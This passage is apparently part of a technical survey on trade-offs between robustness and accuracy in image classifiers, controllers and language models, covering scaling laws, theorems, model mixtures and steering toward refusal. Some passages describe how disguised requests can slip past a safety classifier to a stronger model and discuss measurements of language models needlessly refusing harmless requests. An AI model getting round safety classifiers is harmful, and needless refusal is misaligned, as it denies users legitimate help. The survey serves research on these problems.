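In the second case, the adversary may shift up to a share σ of the probability between outcomes. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, learning the robust policy takes about 50 times fewer samples than learning the ordinary one. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state half the time from any state, so the advantage of a good position is short-lived. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best and worst states differ by at most about 2 points of return, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. Smaller differences are easier to estimate, so fewer samples are needed.

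The result reverses if the designer measures the adversary's changes by chi-squared distance, which lets rare events become many times more likely. At σ = 1, the adversary can turn a 1-in-10,000 event into a 1-in-100 event. The learner must therefore estimate the frequency of rare events accurately, and it can need about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. In 2024, Clavier and colleagues extended the favourable result to a wider family of distances.

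These results concern how much data it takes to find the best robust policy. More data doesn't change how much worse that policy performs in ordinary conditions. The boat's H∞ controller is designed from an exact model and still performs worse than a non-robust controller when there is no wind.

### Larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much larger networks and datasets help on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the loss with

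L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B and E also depend on the data and the training method, and poorer generated pictures raise both B and E.

The fit showed that the previous leader, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, was too large for its data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the WideResNet, and had almost the same natural accuracy. More compute produced a network with 93.7% natural accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack.

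The fit predicts that with further growth, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the remaining 10% is largely due to flaws in the test. Three members of their team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network. Assuming they would get all the other pictures right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Using these labels and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those 727 raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

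The close match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which pictures fooled one particular network. The finding is still compatible with the wide gaps Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10's classes, because they compared unaltered pictures. An altered horse can look like another animal to a person without matching any other picture in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such pictures. Training on them would teach a network wrong labels, as too large an ε does with handwritten digits.

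Since 2024, accuracy on unaltered pictures has improved more than accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues' 2026 network is 1.4 percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures than Bartoldson and colleagues' best 2024 network, but 1.7 points less accurate under attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey is only 1.6 points more accurate under attack than the 2024 network.

Training very few parameters can make a large pretrained network robust, but it does not protect the network's accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts with a vision transformer that labels 96.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack. Its method, SAFT, trains only the parameters with the largest gradients under attack.

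| Parameters trained | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| 3.6%, chosen by SAFT | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| 5.5%, added by LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% |

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources, trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. SAFT does better than LoRA and leaves over 96% of the network unchanged, but it still loses 2.5 more points of natural accuracy than full training does. With a different training loss, SAFT's natural accuracy was 0.8 points higher than full training's. SAFT reduces peak memory by about 15% but saves no time. Data has produced much larger gains, as in the case of Huang and colleagues' transformer.

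Size alone seems to help against weak attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests networks with random changes, masks, overlaid objects and image corruptions, none of them optimised against the network. It finds that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of these attacks by about 13 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, which does optimise against the network, SAFT's pretrained transformer had 0% accuracy before adversarial training.

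*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how much compute is needed to defend language models of different sizes. Its case study uses spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, and attacked by a program that searches for harmful strings of text. The compute needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. On film reviews the exponent was 0.35, with wide uncertainty. Since pretraining compute grows in proportion to size in this family, the defence takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow. Training against a weaker attack did not reach the 10% target at any size.

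A model can also use more computation for each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can make models that read both pictures and text much more robust to attacks, but only if training has taught them to apply their security instructions to attacked inputs. Extra computation that improves ordinary answers doesn't necessarily help under attack.

### Harmless look-alike requests

Language models that over-refuse lack training examples of harmless requests that look harmful. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made Llama models much safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

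Later datasets supply the missing contrast between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. *FalseReject*, a 2025 dataset by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, contains about 16,000 such harmless requests in 44 categories, with answers that explain why the request is acceptable. They report that fine-tuning on it substantially reduced needless refusals without making models less safe. Xue and colleagues' harmless rewrites also reduced Llama 2's needless refusals, but made attacks succeed more often.

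Larger models seem to over-refuse somewhat less, though the evidence is thin. In Cui and colleagues' tests on the full OR-Bench set, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused fewer harmless requests than their 7- and 8-billion-parameter counterparts. But the larger Llama 3 also accepted about a fifth of harmful requests, so it may refuse less partly because it is more permissive overall. A fair test would compare large and small models that accept the same share of harmful requests.

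### Combining an accurate system with a robust one

A system can combine an accurate model with a robust one and rely on the robust one mainly when an attack seems likely. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for image classifiers by taking a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and MixedNUTS rescales the robust classifier's scores to exaggerate this difference. Neither model needs retraining.

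Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the accurate one has 0.4, and the picture shows a cat.

| Situation | Accurate model: cat | Robust model: cat | Average: cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, robust model unsure | 99% | 45% | 67% | Cat |
| Attack, robust model confident | 1% | 90% | 54% | Cat |
| Attack, robust model less confident | 1% | 70% | 42% | Dog |

In the last row, the robust model alone would have been right. An attacker who fully controls the accurate model can change the answer unless the robust model's lead for the right label is at least 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points. The attacker can therefore succeed by shrinking that lead, even if the robust model still favors the right label.

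Bai and colleagues designed attacks against the whole mixture. They report that mixing raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.86 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points. In Bunzel's survey, of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points.

A controller can choose among several policies as it gains experience. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies for robots whose sensors an attacker may falsify. They start with one policy and repeatedly add another that does much better than the existing ones against some attacker. They aim to leave out dominated policies, which a mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. The agent draws a policy at the start of each run, favoring those that have earned high returns.

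The table compares a set of five policies with the single policy that WocaR-PPO trains. "Lowest" is the lowest average return under four attacks.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, natural | WocaR-PPO, lowest | Five policies, natural | Five policies, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
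| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The set of policies did better than WocaR-PPO on both measures for all four robots, so some of WocaR-PPO's natural loss was avoidable. In Walker2d, the set's lowest return under attack is higher than WocaR-PPO's return without an attack. This suggests that better training, and not just the ability to switch policies, explains much of the gain there. Liu and colleagues don't compare the set with an ordinary policy, so the remaining loss is unknown. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods.

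The agent also needs time to find the right policy, up to about 800 runs in their tests. For K policies and T runs, the average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

2 √(K ln K / T)

as a share of the highest possible return. With five policies, that is 20% after 800 runs, and getting it down to 5% takes about 13,000. An average over many runs is a poor measure of safety if one failure can destroy the robot. An attacker could behave harmlessly until the agent favours a less robust policy, then attack once. Liu and colleagues tested attackers that switched on and off, and the set still earned more on average than the single policies, but those attackers did not time their attacks to the agent's choices.

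A system that switches completely from one model to another is even more exposed. Suppose an accurate classifier scores 95% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, a robust one scores 85% and 55%, and a detector sends suspicious pictures to the robust one. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of unaltered pictures and catches 90% of attacks, the combined system scores about 94.5% on unaltered pictures and 49.5% under attack. It recovers nearly all the accuracy that the robust classifier loses on unaltered pictures, and gives up a little robustness. But this assumes the attacks were not designed to fool the detector. If an attacker can get every altered picture past it, they all go to the accurate classifier, and accuracy under attack falls to 0%. The fallback from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model has the same weak point, because a disguised request that the safety classifier misses goes to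 the stronger model.

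## What the impossibility theorems assume

Better data, larger networks and combined systems have recovered much of the natural accuracy lost in robustness training. Several theorems imply that some loss is unavoidable, while others imply that it can be very small. They can all be true because they make different assumptions about the data, the attack and the available systems.

How altered inputs are scored also matters. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) distinguishes irrelevant perturbations, which leave an input's true class unchanged, from relevant ones, which change it. The usual test expects the original label in both cases, as it did for the altered handwritten digits. Liu notes that confusing different definitions of robustness has led to claims that only seem contradictory.

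### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied false sensor readings.)

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of examples it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, because both errors are zero if every example lies on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε away from it.

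Zhang and colleagues divided a line into stripes of width ε, alternating between a positive and a negative class, to show that the two parts can conflict. The table adds the same calculation for wider stripes.

| Stripe width | Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ε | Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
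| 10ε | Follows the stripes | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10ε | Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With narrow stripes, the attacker can move any point into a stripe of the other class, but the test still counts only the original class as correct. If the test used the class of the altered point instead, the classifier that follows the stripes would never be wrong. The conflict also disappears when the stripes are at least 4ε wide, because no classifier then has a lower robust error than the one that follows them. CIFAR-10 is much closer to the wide-stripe case, because the closest training pictures from different classes are nearly 7ε apart at the usual ε of 8/255.

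The equation has been more useful for designing a training method than for proving a limit. Zhang and colleagues used it to design TRADES, which minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much an attack can change the classifier's output. TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with at most 47% for the defences in an earlier survey.

### Classes that overlap

A trade-off can be truly unavoidable when the classes overlap. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes whose examples follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose a single number describes each example. The common class makes up 80% of examples and centres on −1, the rare class centres on 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The most robust classifier then places its boundary at

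ln(0.8 / 0.2) / [2(1 − ε)]

Setting ε = 0 gives the best ordinary classifier, with a boundary at 0.69. At ε = 0.5, the boundary moves to 1.39. The attack in effect brings the two classes closer together, so each example provides less evidence, and the classifier relies more on which class is more common.

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Rare class recognised, no attack |
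|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary, boundary at 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust, boundary at 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always answers with the common class | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The robust classifier loses 2.5 points of natural accuracy, all of it on the rare class. If that class were a disease, the classifier would miss nearly two-thirds of cases even without an attacker.

Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier on such data, some straight boundary does at least as well both with and without an attack, so no network, training method or amount of data can achieve a better trade-off than the best straight boundaries. But the trade-off disappears if the two classes are equally common, because the best boundary is then at 0 with or without an attack. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so this theorem cannot explain the loss of accuracy there.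 With more than two classes, near balance may not be enough to remove the trade-off. In one of their examples, three classes lie in a row and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, and a classifier that never chooses the middle class is more robust than the classifier that is most accurate without an attack.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the frontier for a system that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who can change the inputs by a total size of ε can increase the prediction error by ε times the overall size of the weights. The best defence is to shrink all the weights by the same factor. If the true weights have an overall size of 1, the noise has a variance of 1 and ε is 0.5, the expected squared errors are:

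| Weights, as a share of the true ones | Error with no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 52% (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The first part of the protection adds little ordinary error. Shrinking the weights by a tenth raises the ordinary error by 1% and cuts the error under attack by about 6%.

This trade-off remains even with unlimited data and computing power, but the theorem covers only linear predictors. It also assumes that the perturbations change the correct answer. If an input with a weight of 4 rises by 0.1, the correct answer rises by 0.4, but the test still scores predictions against the old answer. In Raghunathan and colleagues' noiseless linear regression, where the labels were still correct after the inputs were altered, unlabelled data removed the trade-off.

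More data can even introduce the loss in ordinary accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues found that moderate adversarial training lowers a model's ordinary error when the model has more parameters than training examples, and raises it only when data is plentiful. A likely reason is that adversarial training keeps the weights smaller, which limits how much the model fits noise, a greater risk when examples are few.

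Real data may also have structure that weakens the trade-off. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) showed that one model can be nearly optimal both with and without an attack if the inputs vary in only a few underlying ways. Photographs probably have some of this structure, since almost all random combinations of pixels look like static.

### Robustness and simplicity

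Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, but it assumes that any cue an attacker cannot alter is at most 95% accurate. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects this kind of explanation for photographs because people seem to recognise them robustly. In Nakkiran's view, accurate and robust classifiers exist but are more complex than the ones researchers search through.

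Nakkiran's first task has many features, each +1 or −1, and each matches the label 51% of the time. A classifier that adds up 10,000 of these features is right 97.7% of the time. On average, the sum is only 200 from zero on the correct side, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift it by 5,000. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding, as in Schmidt and colleagues' second task, restores the 97.7% accuracy.

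Without rounding, accuracy and robustness conflict. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time with or without an attack. One that adds three features is right 51.5% of the time without an attack and 13% with one. For all classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ. As the natural error approaches zero, the robust error must therefore approach 100%. But this limit comes from the ban on rounding, and neural networks can learn to do something close to rounding.

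In the second, less encouraging task, each input contains a hard puzzle and a faint copy of its solution, and the label is the solution. An ordinary classifier reads the copy. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle, and the time this takes may grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. A perfect robust classifier exists, but nobody could run it on a large puzzle. Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to produce puzzles this hard, but a task might still be too hard for any network of a given size. The loss would then be unavoidable for that network, though a larger one could avoid it.

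### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, place no restriction on the classifier. They compare the classifier that has the lowest possible natural error with the one that has the lowest possible error under attack. Each divides the space of inputs into two regions, one per class. Within any bounded part of that space, the largest distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most

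C · √ε, if the ideal boundary may have corners

C · ε, if the ideal boundary is smooth

where C does not depend on ε. The distance is the largest gap from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other.

Corners matter because the robust classifier cuts them off. Cutting a corner to a depth r shortens the boundary, which reduces the error under attack in proportion to εr. In two dimensions, it also adds natural error proportional to r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. If ε = 0.0001 and the constant of proportionality C is 1, the corner could move by 0.01, 100 times the size of the attack.

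The distance the boundary moves limits the loss of natural accuracy. On the ideal boundary both classes are equally likely, so neither answer is better. Further away, the harm from choosing the wrong side grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If the boundary moves by w, the natural error therefore rises by at most an amount proportional to w², which means ε² for a smooth boundary and ε for one with corners. In the bell-curve example, the loss is 2.5 points at ε = 0.5 but only 0.04 points at ε = 0.1.

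Error under attack can be high even if the robust boundary lies almost exactly on the ideal one, because many examples may lie within ε of the robust boundary, and an attacker can push all of them across. The theorem describes the best robust classifier, which training may not find.

The theorem barely limits where the robust boundary can be for images. In the smooth case, C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At ε = 8/255, the number of dimensions times ε is about 96, although no pixel value can change by more than 1. Unless the remaining factor in C is below about 0.01, the bound allows the robust boundary to be anywhere.

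Morris and colleagues also assume that examples can occur at every point and that the odds of the two classes change steadily across the boundary. Photographs in the standard datasets have wide gaps between classes, which leave room for many equally accurate boundaries, none of which is the ideal one. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work on this case, which found that as ε shrinks, the robust classifier approaches whichever of the equally accurate classifiers has the shortest boundary. For CIFAR-10, the gaps between classes are therefore much better evidence than this theorem that accuracy and robustness are compatible.

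The theorem's finite-data version needs an enormous number of examples. For inputs with d dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is about

(1/ε)^(1.5d), if the ideal boundary has corners

(1/ε)^(2d), if it is smooth

With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, even the smaller formula gives a number with about 6,900 digits. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the requirement to technical details of their proof and hope for something closer to (1/ε)^d, but that number still has about 4,600 digits.

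### Feedback that has to amplify something

For feedback controllers, one limit applies however engineers design or train them. A disturbance such as a gust of wind is a mixture of oscillations at different frequencies. The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of an oscillation at frequency ω. Feedback suppresses the disturbance where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. Bode's sensitivity integral, as Schuster (2025) gives it in *Multivariable Robust Control*, is

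∫ from 0 to ∞ of ln |S(ω)| dω = π · (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

With an unstable pole at 1 radian per second, a small deviation grows about 2.7-fold every second without control. The formula holds only if the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in nearly all physical systems.

If the system is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires equal amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. The engineer Gunter Stein called this the "conservation of sensitivity dirt", according to *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019). If the system is unstable without control, amplification must exceed suppression.

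Suppose a system has one unstable pole at 1 radian per second, and its motors and sensors can respond only up to 10 radians per second. Above that frequency feedback has no effect, so |S| is 1 and ln |S| is 0. Between 0 and 10 radians per second, ln |S| must then average π/10, or 0.314. The controller therefore has to amplify disturbances at some frequency by a factor of at least e^0.314, or 1.37.

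The peak stays that low only if the controller amplifies every disturbance below 10 radians per second by the same factor. A useful controller suppresses slow disturbances, so it has to amplify faster ones by more than that factor. If the sensitivity has one constant value below 5 radians per second and another between 5 and 10, their product must be e^(π/5), or 1.87.

| Sensitivity between 5 and 10 | Sensitivity below 5 |
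|---|---|
| 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 18.7 | 0.1 |

If ordinary disturbances are slow, the right-hand column shows natural performance and the left-hand column shows the worst case. Halving the effect of ordinary disturbances allows an adversary to produce a 3.75-fold amplification by disturbing the system at the right frequency.

Training cannot remove this limit because it follows from stability alone. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show that every controller that stabilises a linear system makes S equal to 0 at each unstable pole. Bode's integral is therefore the same whether an engineer calculated the controller or reinforcement learning found it. Faster hardware does help, since doubling the usable bandwidth to 20 radians per second lowers the minimum peak from 1.37 to 1.17.

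*Gunter Stein's Bode Lecture* (2003) introduces a lecture Stein gave on these limits in 1989. One of the lecture's examples was the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that its designers needed exemptions from the usual robustness requirements.

The formula strictly covers only linear controllers whose settings do not change over time. Although neural networks are nonlinear, a smooth network near a steady state responds to small disturbances almost as a linear controller would, so the limit applies to small disturbances. It does not necessarily apply to large disturbances or to controllers that switch abruptly between modes.

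### Steering a language model

The best-known formula of this kind for language models concerns a single method. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at each layer while the model runs, for example to make it refuse harmful requests. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, score an aligned answer (here a refusal) as +1 and a misaligned one as −1. If B₀ is the average score without steering and r is the steering strength, they prove that

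average score ≥ tanh(a · r + arctanh B₀)

For unrelated questions, let P₀ be the probability of a correct answer without steering. In simplified form, and with high probability,

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + b²r²/2)]

The constants a and b depend on the model and the request. For small r, the first formula rises linearly, unless the model almost never refuses to begin with, while the second falls by an amount proportional to r². The drop is quadratic because steering acts like random noise on unrelated questions, making some wrong answers more likely and others less likely, and these changes nearly cancel. For example, raising one score by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 1.105 and lowering another by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 0.905, so the average weight rises by only 0.5%.

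The next table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters. It assumes a model that at first refuses 25% of harmful requests and answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused, at least | Questions answered correctly, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 79.5% |
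| 1 | 71% | 78.0% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 69.2% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 49.2% |

The first half unit of steering raises refusals by 23 points and lowers the limit on correct answers by half a point. Going from 2.5 to 5 units raises refusals by 2 points and lowers the limit by 20. A developer who steers a model should therefore do it gently and use other defences for the remaining harmful requests.

The formula gives an upper limit on helpfulness. The true loss could be larger than the formula implies, so the formula alone does not prove that gentle steering is safe for helpfulness. The evidence that small interventions do little harm comes from experiments. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's behaviour, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions had fallen only moderately at that strength. Accuracy on programming problems also peaked near zero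 steering and fell slowly at first.

Over-refusal probably behaves differently. A harmless request about killing a computer process is related to refusal, so a vector that promotes refusal pushes the model in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise. Needless refusals of such requests should then rise linearly with steering strength, as correct refusals do. Wolf and colleagues measured knowledge and programming, so their results describe something closer to a safety tax than to over-refusal.

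Wolf and colleagues also note that fine-tuning need not add this kind of noise, which gives it an advantage in preserving helpfulness. The limit their formulas describe therefore doesn't hold for language models in general, but the limit on dual-use requests with identical wording applies to every method that uses only the text.

### The theorems compared

| Result | System | What it applies to | Key assumption | Does it hold in practice? |
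|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy and robustness conflict on narrow stripes | Classifiers | Any classifier | An attack can move every example into the other class | Not for usual attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| Tsipras and colleagues: accuracy above 95% makes a classifier fragile | Classifiers | Any classifier | No robust cue is more than 95% accurate | Unknown for photographs |
| Dobriban and colleagues: the robust boundary shifts towards the rare class | Classifiers | Any classifier | Two overlapping bell curves, one class more common | Not for CIFAR-10; plausible for some medical data |
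| Javanmard and colleagues: robustness requires smaller weights | Predictors of a number | Linear predictors | Attacks change the right answer, but the test does not | Not for neural networks that classify pictures |
| Nakkiran, first task: accurate simple classifiers are fragile | Classifiers | Sums of features | The classifier cannot round its inputs | No |
| Nakkiran, second task: robustness takes too much computation | Classifiers | Any classifier that runs in a feasible time | Without the fragile cue, the task is extremely hard | Unknown |
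| Yang and colleagues: an accurate and robust classifier exists | Classifiers | The best possible classifier | Classes are more than 2ε apart | Yes, for the pictures measured |
| Morris and colleagues: the robust boundary stays near the ideal one | Classifiers | The best possible classifier | No gaps between classes; enormous datasets in the finite version | Not for photographs |
| Li and colleagues: the ordinary optimal policy is also robust | Controllers with false observations | The best possible policy | No allowed false observation calls for a different action | Plausible for some video games, approximate for robots |
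| Lee and colleagues: upper and lower bounds on the price | Linear controllers that see the full state | The best ordinary and robust controllers | An exact linear model and moderate caution | Roughly, for well-understood machines |
| Bode's integral: feedback must amplify some disturbances | Linear feedback systems | Any stabilising linear controller | Limited usable bandwidth | Yes |
| Wolf and colleagues: refusals rise linearly and the loss grows with the square | Language models | Steering with fixed vectors | Steering acts as random noise on other requests | Roughly for general questions; probably not for harmless requests that look harmful |
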